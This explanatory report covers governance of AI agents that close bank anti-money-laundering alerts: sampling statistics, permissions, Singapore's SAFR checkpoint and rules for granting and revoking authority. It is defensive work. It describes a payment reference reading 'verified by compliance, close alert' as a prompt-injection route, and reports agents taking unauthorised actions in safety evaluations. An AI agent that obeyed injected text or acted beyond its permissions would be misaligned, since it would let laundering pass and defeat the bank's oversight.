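Each test gives an agent at the limit, with a true rate of 0.06 percent, a 5 percent chance of passing. The bank has to choose which test to use before it starts. If it keeps testing new samples after a failure, that agent has a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

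At the imaginary bank from the previous section, the agent closes 7,000 alerts a week and saves between 875 and 1,625 hours. Checking 5,000 closures would take about as many hours as the agent saves in one and a half to three weeks, which seems manageable once a quarter. But if the bank checks 5 percent of closures, or 350 a week, it needs 14 weeks to reach 5,000. By then the agent will have closed about 100,000 alerts, including 60 wrongly if its error rate is at the limit.

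Showing that an agent meets this standard is harder for small banks, because the necessary sample barely depends on the size of the bank. The community bank in the GAO study reviewed about 7,000 alerts in a year, so it would have to recheck most of a year's alerts. A small bank could keep a person in charge of closures, or it could rely partly on tests at other banks, though its customers and data may differ from theirs.

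### When the checkers make mistakes

The arithmetic above assumes that the person checking a closure can always tell whether it was wrong. If the checker overlooks a share *q* of wrong closures, the upper limit after a clean sample rises to

3 / (*n*(1 − *q*))

If the checker misses 20 percent of errors, 5,000 clean closures put the upper limit on the error rate at 0.075 percent instead of 0.06 percent. The bank needs 6,250 clean closures to bring the limit back to 0.06 percent. If the checker approves everything, the sample provides no evidence, however large it is.

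Checkers can also object to correct closures. Even if they do this only once in every 1,000 cases, a sample of 5,000 will contain five false objections on average, and a perfect agent will have less than a 1 percent chance of drawing no objections. A second, more experienced reviewer should therefore examine every objection before the bank counts the closure as wrong.

The bank can estimate *q* by mixing old cases that led to SARs into the sample, with names and dates changed. If checkers miss 10 of 50 such cases, *q* is about 20 percent. Checkers should decide without seeing the agent's explanation, and preferably without knowing which alerts the agent closed, because a checker who knows an alert was already closed has little reason to expect a crime.

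Tests on past alerts have a related weakness, because they treat analysts' mistakes as correct answers. Madhu Nadig, Flagright's chief technology officer, told PYMNTS that a bank can run the company's agent on historical alerts and compare its answers with analysts' decisions before deciding whether to deploy it. Suppose analysts wrongly closed 100 suspicious alerts. An agent that matches every analyst decision, including those 100 mistakes, gets a perfect score, while a better agent that escalates those alerts appears to have made 100 needless escalations. The test can find obvious faults, but it cannot show that an agent is better than the analysts.

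Models trained on old reports inherit the same gap. One Singapore bank scores customers by how closely they resemble people it has already reported, and reviews only those above a set score. According to the paper, the model isn't tuned to recognise new kinds of crime immediately. Nobody reviews lower-scoring customers in that process, so the bank may never file reports on them for the model to learn from.

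### One mistake repeated thousands of times

A low average error rate can hide a serious fault in one small group. Suppose 100 of the agent's 7,000 weekly closures concern restaurants, and it wrongly closes four of those because it accepts "busy season" as an explanation too readily. If it makes no other mistakes, its overall error rate is 0.057 percent, just under the limit. A 5 percent random sample has only a 19 percent chance of including any of the four in a given week. If the bank checks all 100 restaurant closures instead, it will see all four.

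It makes sense for a bank to check a random sample of all the alerts its agent closes, plus extra alerts from groups that share an explanation or a type of business. Reviewers can use the random sample to estimate the overall error rate and the extra checks to find errors that the agent repeats. The bank should keep the two sets of results separate, because including the extra checks would distort the estimated rate.

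Other agents may not provide an independent check. According to The Tribune, McKinsey estimates that 30 to 50 percent of a network of agents may need to be devoted to quality assurance and traceability. Checking agents can catch wrong totals and missing records. But if they run on the same language model as the agent that closed the alert, they may accept "busy season" as an explanation just as readily, so their agreement would be weak evidence that closing the alert was right.

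An agent's error rate can drift as customers, data feeds or the model itself change. Suppose the rate jumps from 0.02 to 0.2 percent. With 350 checks a week, the bank has about an even chance of finding a wrong closure in the first week, but it would also find one about every 14 weeks at the old rate. A rule that raises an alarm after two wrong closures in four weeks would catch the jump within four weeks 77 percent of the time, with a false alarm in about 3 percent of normal four-week periods. The agent would wrongly close about 56 alerts in the first four weeks after the jump.

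The count should restart after a material change to the agent, because the old samples came from a different version. Hsu and colleagues' triage example, which doesn't allow closure, expires after a month. The imaginary bank would have to review about a sixth of its closures to collect 5,000 checks in a month.

### Criminals who learn the limits

Criminals who already keep their deposits below the reporting threshold could also keep their activity within the limit for alerts that an agent can close alone. Although they can't see the alerts, they could estimate the limit from which accounts keep working and which ones lead to questions or restrictions. An employee who knows the limit could also sell that information.

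Under the illustrative conditions, one account could move about $60,000 a year in transactions whose alerts the agent is allowed to close, so a large network using a hundred such accounts could move $6 million. The criminals might use other people's accounts. According to the Association of Banks in Singapore, some people there sold their logins for Singpass, the national digital identity, which let criminals open bank accounts in the sellers' names. A long-standing customer who sells access to an existing account also gives the buyer a low risk rating and a clean history.

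Random checks are likely to reach such a network. If each of the hundred accounts produces one alert and the bank checks 5 percent of closures, it has a 99 percent chance of checking at least one of the network's alerts. But the reviewer sees only a single customer with $12,000 in plausible deposits and may well agree with the closure.

Reviewers therefore need to see connections between customers. In one investigation described in the Singapore paper, a bank used network software to find that three companies paying its customer shared an address. A reviewer who looked only at the size of one company's payments would have missed this link. One of the companies was under sanctions, and more than a year later, news reports described the other two as fronts for a sanctioned bank. The investigation led to eight suspicious transaction reports.

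Keeping the exact limits confidential and sending some eligible alerts to people before closure both help for a while, but they don't protect a category that the bank never revises. The scam model in Singapore retunes itself daily or almost continuously to keep up with new schemes. This suits a bank that soon learns which payments were scams. For money laundering, frequent retraining on unverified closures could lead the system to classify the laundering it previously missed as innocent.

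### What Starling and two vendors have disclosed

Starling's agent, which makes decisions in 17 seconds, is the most prominent possible case of a named bank closing alerts automatically. According to The Paypers, Starling built the agent into its core banking system, so the agent doesn't have to wait for data from separate systems. Bernadette Smith, the bank's chief customer and banking officer, expects compliance to depend in future on agents like this rather than on larger teams of analysts.

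That suggests a wish to reduce human review, but it doesn't show how much review there is now. Starling has not published its alert volumes, false-positive rates or previous investigation times. One copy of the agent running around the clock could decide about 5,000 alerts a day. If people spent 30 minutes checking each one, they would need 2,500 hours for each day's alerts, so the agent's speed would make little difference to the bank's capacity if people reviewed every alert.

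In January 2023, Starling discovered that its automated screening system had been checking customers against only a fraction of the UK sanctions list since 2017. The UK's financial regulator, the FCA (2024), found that the bank's controls had not kept up with its growth and fined it £28,959,426, reduced from nearly £41 million because Starling agreed to settle. The FCA said the fine also covered over 54,000 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after promising not to.

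The fine concerns older systems, and the bank has since set up programmes to fix the problems, so it is not direct evidence about the new agent. It still shows why sampling closed alerts is not enough. A name missing from the screening list produces no alert, so a bank could check every closure for five years without discovering the omission. The Paypers reports that Starling had no management information on sanctions alert volumes and trends, and no formal method for testing its screening. A bank whose agent closes alerts needs both, because an unexpected fall in alerts may be the only sign that something earlier in the process has broken.

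Flagright and Sigma360 both give banks the option of letting an agent close low-risk alerts alone, though the available descriptions come from the vendors themselves. A bank uploads its written procedures to Flagright's software, which uses them to configure the agent. But procedures for analysts often leave "low-risk" to the reader's judgement, so somebody still has to define the term as conditions that software can check.

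Sigma360's agent reviews name matches and can either recommend an outcome or close the alert itself, according to Help Net Security's *Sigma360 AI Investigator Agent reduces manual reviews*. The company claims the agent cuts manual match reviews by up to 90 percent. A dashboard tracks how often analysts override the agent, which works as a measure when the agent only makes recommendations. Once it closes alerts alone, analysts no longer see most of its decisions, so overrides can fall to almost zero even if the agent hasn't improved.

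No bank appears to have published a measured wrong-closure rate for an AI agent as of October 2026. FNBO's figure, reported by Crosman, measures research time. PYMNTS's *Incore Bank's AI Hits 99% Accuracy on KYC Checks* reports on a test at a Swiss bank, but the test covered identity and background checks, and a person made the final decision. Even 99 percent accuracy on alerts would not establish the wrong-closure rate. When 4 percent of alerts are reportable, a program that closes everything is 96 percent accurate. An agent with 99 percent accuracy makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 alerts, which could be needless escalations, wrong closures, or a mix of both.

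### Agents compared with tired analysts

The strongest argument for letting agents close low-risk alerts alone is that people are also unreliable at this work. An analyst who has closed 40 restaurant alerts that morning may not read the next one carefully, while an agent does not get tired. Two findings give this some support. McKinsey found that agents write more complete reports, and Sardine found that reviewers often depart from policy.

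But both findings come from companies that sell agents or advice about them, and neither compares how often agents and analysts wrongly close alerts. McKinsey cites evaluations in which agents gave different answers to the same input.

An agent's consistency also makes its errors much easier to repair, although a repeated error does more damage than a scattered one until someone notices it. When a bank discovers that its analysts have misunderstood seasonal businesses, it has to retrain them all and can't easily tell which past decisions the misunderstanding affected. If an agent has made the same mistake, the bank can correct its instructions once and rerun the old closures. At 17 seconds per alert, one copy of the agent could re-examine 100,000 alerts in about 20 days, whereas analysts would need 50,000 hours.

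A bank could compare the agent with its analysts by giving both the same eligible alerts, with known suspicious cases mixed in. The analysts should work at their normal pace and not know which alerts belong to the test, or they will take more care than usual. Suppose 7,000 eligible alerts include seven reportable ones. Analysts who miss 20 percent of the reportable alerts would wrongly close one or two and spend 3,500 hours on the reviews. An agent that misses 25 percent would wrongly close about two, at a small fraction of the cost. Seven reportable alerts are far too few to show which is better, so the test needs the known suspicious cases as well.

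## How the limits are enforced and changed

An agent that does well in such a comparison still has to handle only the types of alerts the bank tested it on. In the sample matrix, an agent may close a Level 1 structuring alert on its own if the customer is low-risk and the deposits total less than $15,000. It may never decide whether to file a SAR. Neither rule restricts the agent until somebody builds it into software settings that the agent can't change.

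### From a cell to a limit

The first setting is the agent's credential. The agent signs in to the bank's systems with its own account, which has a list of permissions. For the SAR row, the bank leaves out the permission to submit reports, so the filing system rejects any report the agent tries to file, as it would reject a junior analyst's.

The bank also chooses the agent's tools. An agent can act only through the tools its developers connect to it, such as one that searches transactions or one that drafts a narrative, so an agent with no tool that can file reports can't file them. Hsu and colleagues include this measure among 55 controls that a bank can combine into a control envelope, the set of safeguards around an agent. They recommend using several kinds together because each catches different failures. For example, leaving out the tool for closing alerts doesn't stop an agent from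 closing them if it can write to the whole case system, like the agent whose bank only wanted it to save notes. That bank can replace the write access with a tool that only adds text to the notes field.

Where the matrix lets an agent propose an action but leaves the decision to a person, the bank needs an approval gate, which is software that holds the action until an analyst approves it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* describes finance departments that tie each approval to an exact amount, recipient and account, so that the agent can't change the payment after approval. A compliance team could tie each approval to the alert, the proposed outcome and the records the analyst saw. If the restaurant owner then made another deposit before the closure went through, the approval would lapse and the analyst would review the case again.

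The last measure is a log of every tool call, stored where the agent can't edit it. The bank needs this log to find out whether the other three measures worked, although the log prevents nothing by itself.

A bank could instead write the limit into the agent's prompt, such as "never close an alert above $15,000". This is quicker to set up but much weaker, because a language model reads the instruction along with everything else in the case. That may include text written by a criminal, such as a payment reference that reads "verified by compliance, close alert". The model will usually follow the bank's instruction, but nothing outside the model stops it when it doesn't. Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed in 2026 that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took 19 unauthorised actions in 122 safety-evaluation runs, according to SC Media's *The API was built for applications*.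 The prompt is still the right place for matters of judgement, such as how closely this year's deposits should match last year's, because they can't be written as permissions.

Someone also has to check that the settings match the matrix. Hsu and colleagues grade the evidence for a Profile at three levels. At Level 1, the bank compares its documents with its actual settings, which would reveal a credential that can write to customer records when the policy allows only reading. At Level 2, the bank tests the running agent, for example by giving it a case designed to make it close an alert it shouldn't. At Level 3, an independent assessor runs the tests. The overall level is the lowest the agent reaches on any of the Profile's four parts (tier, domain, actions and controls), so an excellent test of the agent's permissions can't make up for an untested claim about the bank's analysts.

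### Singapore's checkpoint for each action

Each closure has to be checked against the customer and amount limits in the closure cell before it takes effect. Permissions alone can't enforce those limits, because a permission to close alerts applies to every alert the account can reach.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published a design for such a check in July 2026. It developed Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) with eight financial and payments companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. SAFR places a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* (2026) lists its four components:

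- Agent identity ties each proposed action to a registered agent.
- The controls repository holds the bank's rules, drawn from law, policy and product terms.
- The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and picks one of four results.
- The audit log records every result in a form that nobody can change unnoticed.

When the agent proposes to close the restaurant owner's second alert, for $12,000, the checkpoint first looks up the agent in the register and confirms that it is the version the bank approved. It then retrieves the rules for closing structuring alerts, including the $15,000 limit on the customer's total over 90 days. The engine adds the $30,000 from the first alert, finds the total over the limit and sends the closure to an analyst. If the limit applied to each alert separately, the engine would allow the closure. In both cases the log records the proposal, the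 rules and the result.

The conditions in this table are invented, but the four results come from SAFR.

| Result | When a bank might choose it | What happens to the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The alert meets every condition | It closes |
| Proceed but flag | The alert meets every condition, but the total is just under the limit | It closes, and a reviewer checks it later |
| Send to a person | The total is over the limit, or a record is missing | It stays open until an analyst decides |
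| Reject | The alert concerns terrorist financing, or the agent isn't registered to close alerts | It stays open, and the bank finds out why the agent tried |

Rajah & Tann Asia calls the third result "escalate". This differs from escalating an alert, because the person who receives the proposed closure may be a first-level analyst.

The checkpoint depends on accurate facts. Under SAFR, each proposed action comes with a record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. If the agent writes that record and has counted one deposit too few, the engine will approve a closure based on the wrong total. A bank should therefore have the engine fetch the total, the risk rating and any earlier SARs from the source systems. Even then, the engine only confines the agent's judgement to the alerts where the bank has decided to trust it, without checking the judgement itself.

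A bank can install the checkpoint in two ways, according to Fintech News Singapore. It can build the agent to produce a record before each action, or it can put a gateway in front of an existing agent to intercept its calls to other systems. The gateway is probably easier to add to a product the bank has bought, but it misses any call that bypasses it. With either method, the case system should reject any closure the checkpoint hasn't approved.

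Nobody appears to have published a test of SAFR on financial crime alerts. The published trials cover payments and treasury, wealth management, and work with clients. A bank that wants to try it can start from open-source code that MAS has released through its Future of Finance Institute, according to *MAS flags risks of using AI agents in digital-asset trading* (Tan, 2026).

SAFR is also not supervisory guidance. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes that it neither sets supervisory expectations nor anticipates future ones. Tarry Singh's *Singapore's Rulebook for Agentic Finance* (2026), an essay by an AI consultant, says SAFR turns these checks into supervisory expectations, which contradicts SAFR's stated status. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore* (2026) more carefully predicts that inspectors will eventually ask about SAFR, because earlier voluntary MAS frameworks developed that way.

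The expectations that do apply are in the AI risk guidelines that MAS issued on 7 October 2026. The guidelines take effect in two phases, in October 2027 and October 2028, and MAS plans to consult in 2027 on further guidance for agents, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector* (2026). The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that banks will have to keep an inventory of their AI that names the people accountable for it, and assess how much autonomy each system has. A delegation matrix with named owners would meet a good part of these requirements.

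### Approval by reflex

Software can require an analyst to click "approve" but can't ensure that the analyst reviews the proposal. Hsu and colleagues therefore place an agent in T2, where a person approves each material action, only if the approval log shows that people really review its proposals. If the log shows that people approve them reflexively, the agent counts as T3, the tier for agents that handle a whole task and ask for help when unsure.

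They suggest several indicators of whether analysts are really reviewing proposals or approving them by reflex, including how long analysts take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen showed them the record the action would change. They set no thresholds and acknowledge that someone still has to test which values distinguish the two.

Each indicator is ambiguous by itself. A 40-second approval might be careless, or the alert might be an obvious duplicate. A low rejection rate might mean that the agent is very good. The bank can settle the second question if it knows how often the agent is wrong, for example from a sample that senior investigators decided without seeing its proposals. If a share *e* of proposals is wrong and analysts reject a share *r*, the share of errors they catch is at most

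*r* / *e*

Suppose 4 percent of proposals are wrong and analysts reject 0.5 percent of all proposals. Even if every rejection is correct, the analysts catch only one error in eight.

The bank measures the same thing more directly by occasionally replacing a real proposal with a wrong one, such as a recommendation to close the restaurant alert based on only seven of the ten deposits. If the analyst approves it, the software blocks the closure and returns the alert to the queue, so the test does no harm. The planted errors have to vary, because analysts who learn to spot one type may still miss real errors. Hsu and colleagues list as an open question whether such tests predict how people react to unusual cases in real work.

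If the bank with 10,000 alerts a week plants an error in one of every 50 proposals, the 200 tests take 50 hours a week at 15 minutes each, or 2 percent of its review time under the recommend-only design. Within a week, the bank has a fairly precise estimate of the share of planted errors the whole team catches. But each of the 83 analysts sees only two or three planted errors each week, so collecting 50 for any one person would take about five months. This is a practical reason to judge the process rather than individuals. Hsu and colleagues also want labour protections and safeguards against punitive use. Analysts who expect punishment for fast approvals can leave a file open for another two minutes without reviewing it more carefully.

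If the results are poor, the T2 claim fails and the bank has two options. It can restore real review, for instance by giving each analyst fewer alerts or by hiding the agent's proposal until the analyst has recorded a view. This takes more analyst time. Alternatively, the bank can accept that the agent is effectively closing alerts and put it through the tests for an agent with that authority, though this option may be unavailable in the EU for decisions that require meaningful human intervention.

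### Gaining authority

A bank should require more evidence as it gives an agent more authority. Chia Der Jiun, the managing director of MAS, drew the same lesson from SAFR's first phase, according to The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief*. Hsu and colleagues list silent running, staged rollout and sampled review among their controls, but they don't set tests for moving an agent from one stage to the next. The following steps are one way to set those tests for an agent that closes low-risk structuring alerts. The thresholds are illustrative.

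| Step | What the agent does | What people do | Test for the next step | Who signs the promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Works on live alerts, but analysts don't see its proposals | Decide every alert as usual | Misses no more known suspicious cases than analysts do; invents no facts; attempts no prohibited action | Owner of the row |
| Recommendation | Shows analysts a proposed outcome | Decide every alert | Analysts catch at least 80 percent of planted errors; wrong closure proposals are rare among low-risk alerts | Owner, independent testing team and compliance officer |
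| Closure with full review | Closes eligible alerts | Recheck every closure within two days | No more than three wrong closures in about 12,900 | Owner, testing team and compliance officer |
| Closure with sampled review | Closes eligible alerts | Recheck a random sample and extra cases from riskier groups | None; the same evidence supports renewal | The same three people renew it each month |

Silent running is safe but slow. In a category where 0.1 percent of alerts are reportable, 7,000 alerts a week contain about seven reportable ones, so the bank would have to add old cases or wait months for a useful comparison. When the agent and an analyst disagree, a senior investigator should decide which answer was right without knowing which came from the agent.

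Closure with full review tests things that recommendations can't, such as whether the checkpoint excludes the right alerts and whether reopening a closed alert works. It saves no time, and Unit21's ladder skips it, going from recommending to closing with sampled checks. But collecting evidence takes the least extra work at this step, because the reviewers needed to recheck every closure are still there. The imaginary bank would reach 12,900 closures in less than two weeks. After it has moved those reviewers to other work, checking the same sample would take 6,450 extra hours. Reviewers should decide each alert before they see what the agent did, or they will approve closures by reflex at this step too.

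The owner of the row can approve the first promotion alone because analysts still make every decision afterwards. Later promotions need a signature from someone who gains nothing from a shorter queue, such as an independent testing team. The compliance officer should also sign before the agent closes anything, just as the officer or senior management would approve a change to the monitoring rules. The signed file should also satisfy an examiner. *Agent Risk Management*, an essay on delegated autonomy, reduces an examiner's likely questions to what standard the bank set, how it tested the system, whether the system passed, and whether an informed outsider would find the approach reasonable. A bank that chose its threshold after seeing the results would have trouble showing that its approach was reasonable.

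### Losing authority

Hsu and colleagues give each Profile an expiry date, which is a month away in their alert-triage example, and an invalidation list of changes that end the claim early or require new tests. Changes that normally void a Profile include a new domain, a more consequential type of action, the removal of a critical control, new access, a new chain of delegation between agents, and any change to the model or surrounding software that could alter tested behaviour. Software can read the list and suspend an agent without waiting for a meeting. In their example of an agent that handles payment problems, the bank suspends the Profile after the vendor releases a new model version, and the governance committee sees the suspension in its inventory the same day.

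For the closing agent, a bank might apply the idea like this.

| Event | What the agent loses | How it regains it |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | All closing authority | Tests on past alerts, then closure with full review |
| New tool or wider access | Authority in every row the tool could affect | Tests for prohibited actions, then closure with full review |
| New alert type | Nothing in existing rows | The new type starts at silent running |
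| One missed case | Closures with the same reason code | The bank corrects the cause and rechecks old closures with that code |
| Repeated wrong closures in the random sample | All closing authority | Closure with full review until it passes again |
| Attempt at a prohibited action | All authority to act | The bank finds the cause, then restarts silent running |
| A month without renewal | All closing authority | Fresh evidence and new signatures |

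Banks have to limit their response to a missed case. An agent that wrongly closes 0.02 percent of alerts, a third of the break-even rate, makes one or two mistakes in a week of 7,000 closures. If every mistake ended an agent's authority to close alerts, no agent would keep that authority for long. But a single mistake does justify stopping closures that rest on the same reasoning, since agents tend to repeat their errors.

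The monthly expiry works best as a setting. Hsu and colleagues raise the possibility of revoking a Profile automatically every few weeks unless the bank renews it on fresh evidence. A bank could issue the closing permission for 30 days at a time, so that the agent stops closing alerts if nobody renews it. Suspending an agent should also be much easier than promoting it. Any duty manager should be able to withdraw the permission, but only the original signatories should be able to restore it. According to Tarry Singh, DBS already removes a model from live use automatically when one of its measures crosses a set threshold, then runs it in a separate test environment.

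### The cost of retesting

One month is a short period for an agent that closes alerts. If the imaginary bank checks 5,000 closures a month, the checks take 2,500 hours, or about a third to two-thirds of the hours the agent saves. That may still be worthwhile, but the bank should include those hours in its business case. Hsu and colleagues expect Levels 1 and 2 to be inexpensive, though they plan to examine in trials whether the findings justify the cost of testing. Their monthly example is for an agent that only recommends, so a longer period would be hard to justify for one that closes alerts without better evidence.

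A team that faces 2,500 hours of checking after every model update has a reason to stay on an old version with known faults, or to describe a significant change as a minor one. Hsu and colleagues try to reduce this burden by separating changes that void a Profile from those that need only partial retesting and those that don't matter. But they haven't worked out how to tell the three kinds apart, and list the question for further research.

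A fixed set of past alerts could reduce the staff time needed for most retests. Suppose the set contains 5,000 alerts for which senior investigators have already settled the right answer. At Starling's speed of 17 seconds per alert, one copy of the new version could work through them in about a day. If its outcome differs from the old version's on 2 percent of them, people have to review only 100 alerts, which takes 50 hours. They would quickly see if an update had made the agent more willing to accept seasonal explanations. The bank would still need live samples and have to keep adding recent cases, because a fixed set can't test how the agent handles a laundering scheme that appeared last month. A bank that can choose when to adopt a new model version can also test on its own schedule rather than the vendor's.

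### Promotion when the queue grows

A bank most wants to let an agent close alerts alone when its analysts have too many to review, but that is also when their acceptance rate is least reliable as evidence of the agent's accuracy. Suppose 4 percent of the agent's proposals are wrong and analysts with enough time catch three-quarters of the errors, so they accept 97 percent of its proposals. If the number of alerts doubles and the hurried analysts catch only a quarter of the errors, acceptance rises to 99 percent. On a dashboard, the agent appears to have improved, although its accuracy hasn't changed.

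The bank should therefore leave acceptance rates out of its promotion test, or count them only for periods in which analysts caught enough planted errors. It should also leave out queue length. U.S. Bank based the number of alerts it investigated on its staffing, and a bank that promotes an agent because it is short of analysts makes much the same mistake. If the queue is growing, the bank has good reason to start the tests sooner, hire temporary reviewers or put the riskiest alerts first.

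The pressure continues after promotion, because a bank that has cut staff may be unable to take the authority back. The imaginary bank needs 25 to 50 analysts while its agent closes 70 percent of alerts, 83 if the agent returns to recommending, and 167 if the agent is switched off. Tarry Singh cites an unnamed review from June 2026 in which most of the US banks surveyed had no tested procedure for shutting down their generative AI. For an agent that closes alerts, such a test has to include the people who would take over the alerts. The bank could keep trained staff in other departments on call or contract with an outside firm, and test once a year how many alerts they can review in a week.
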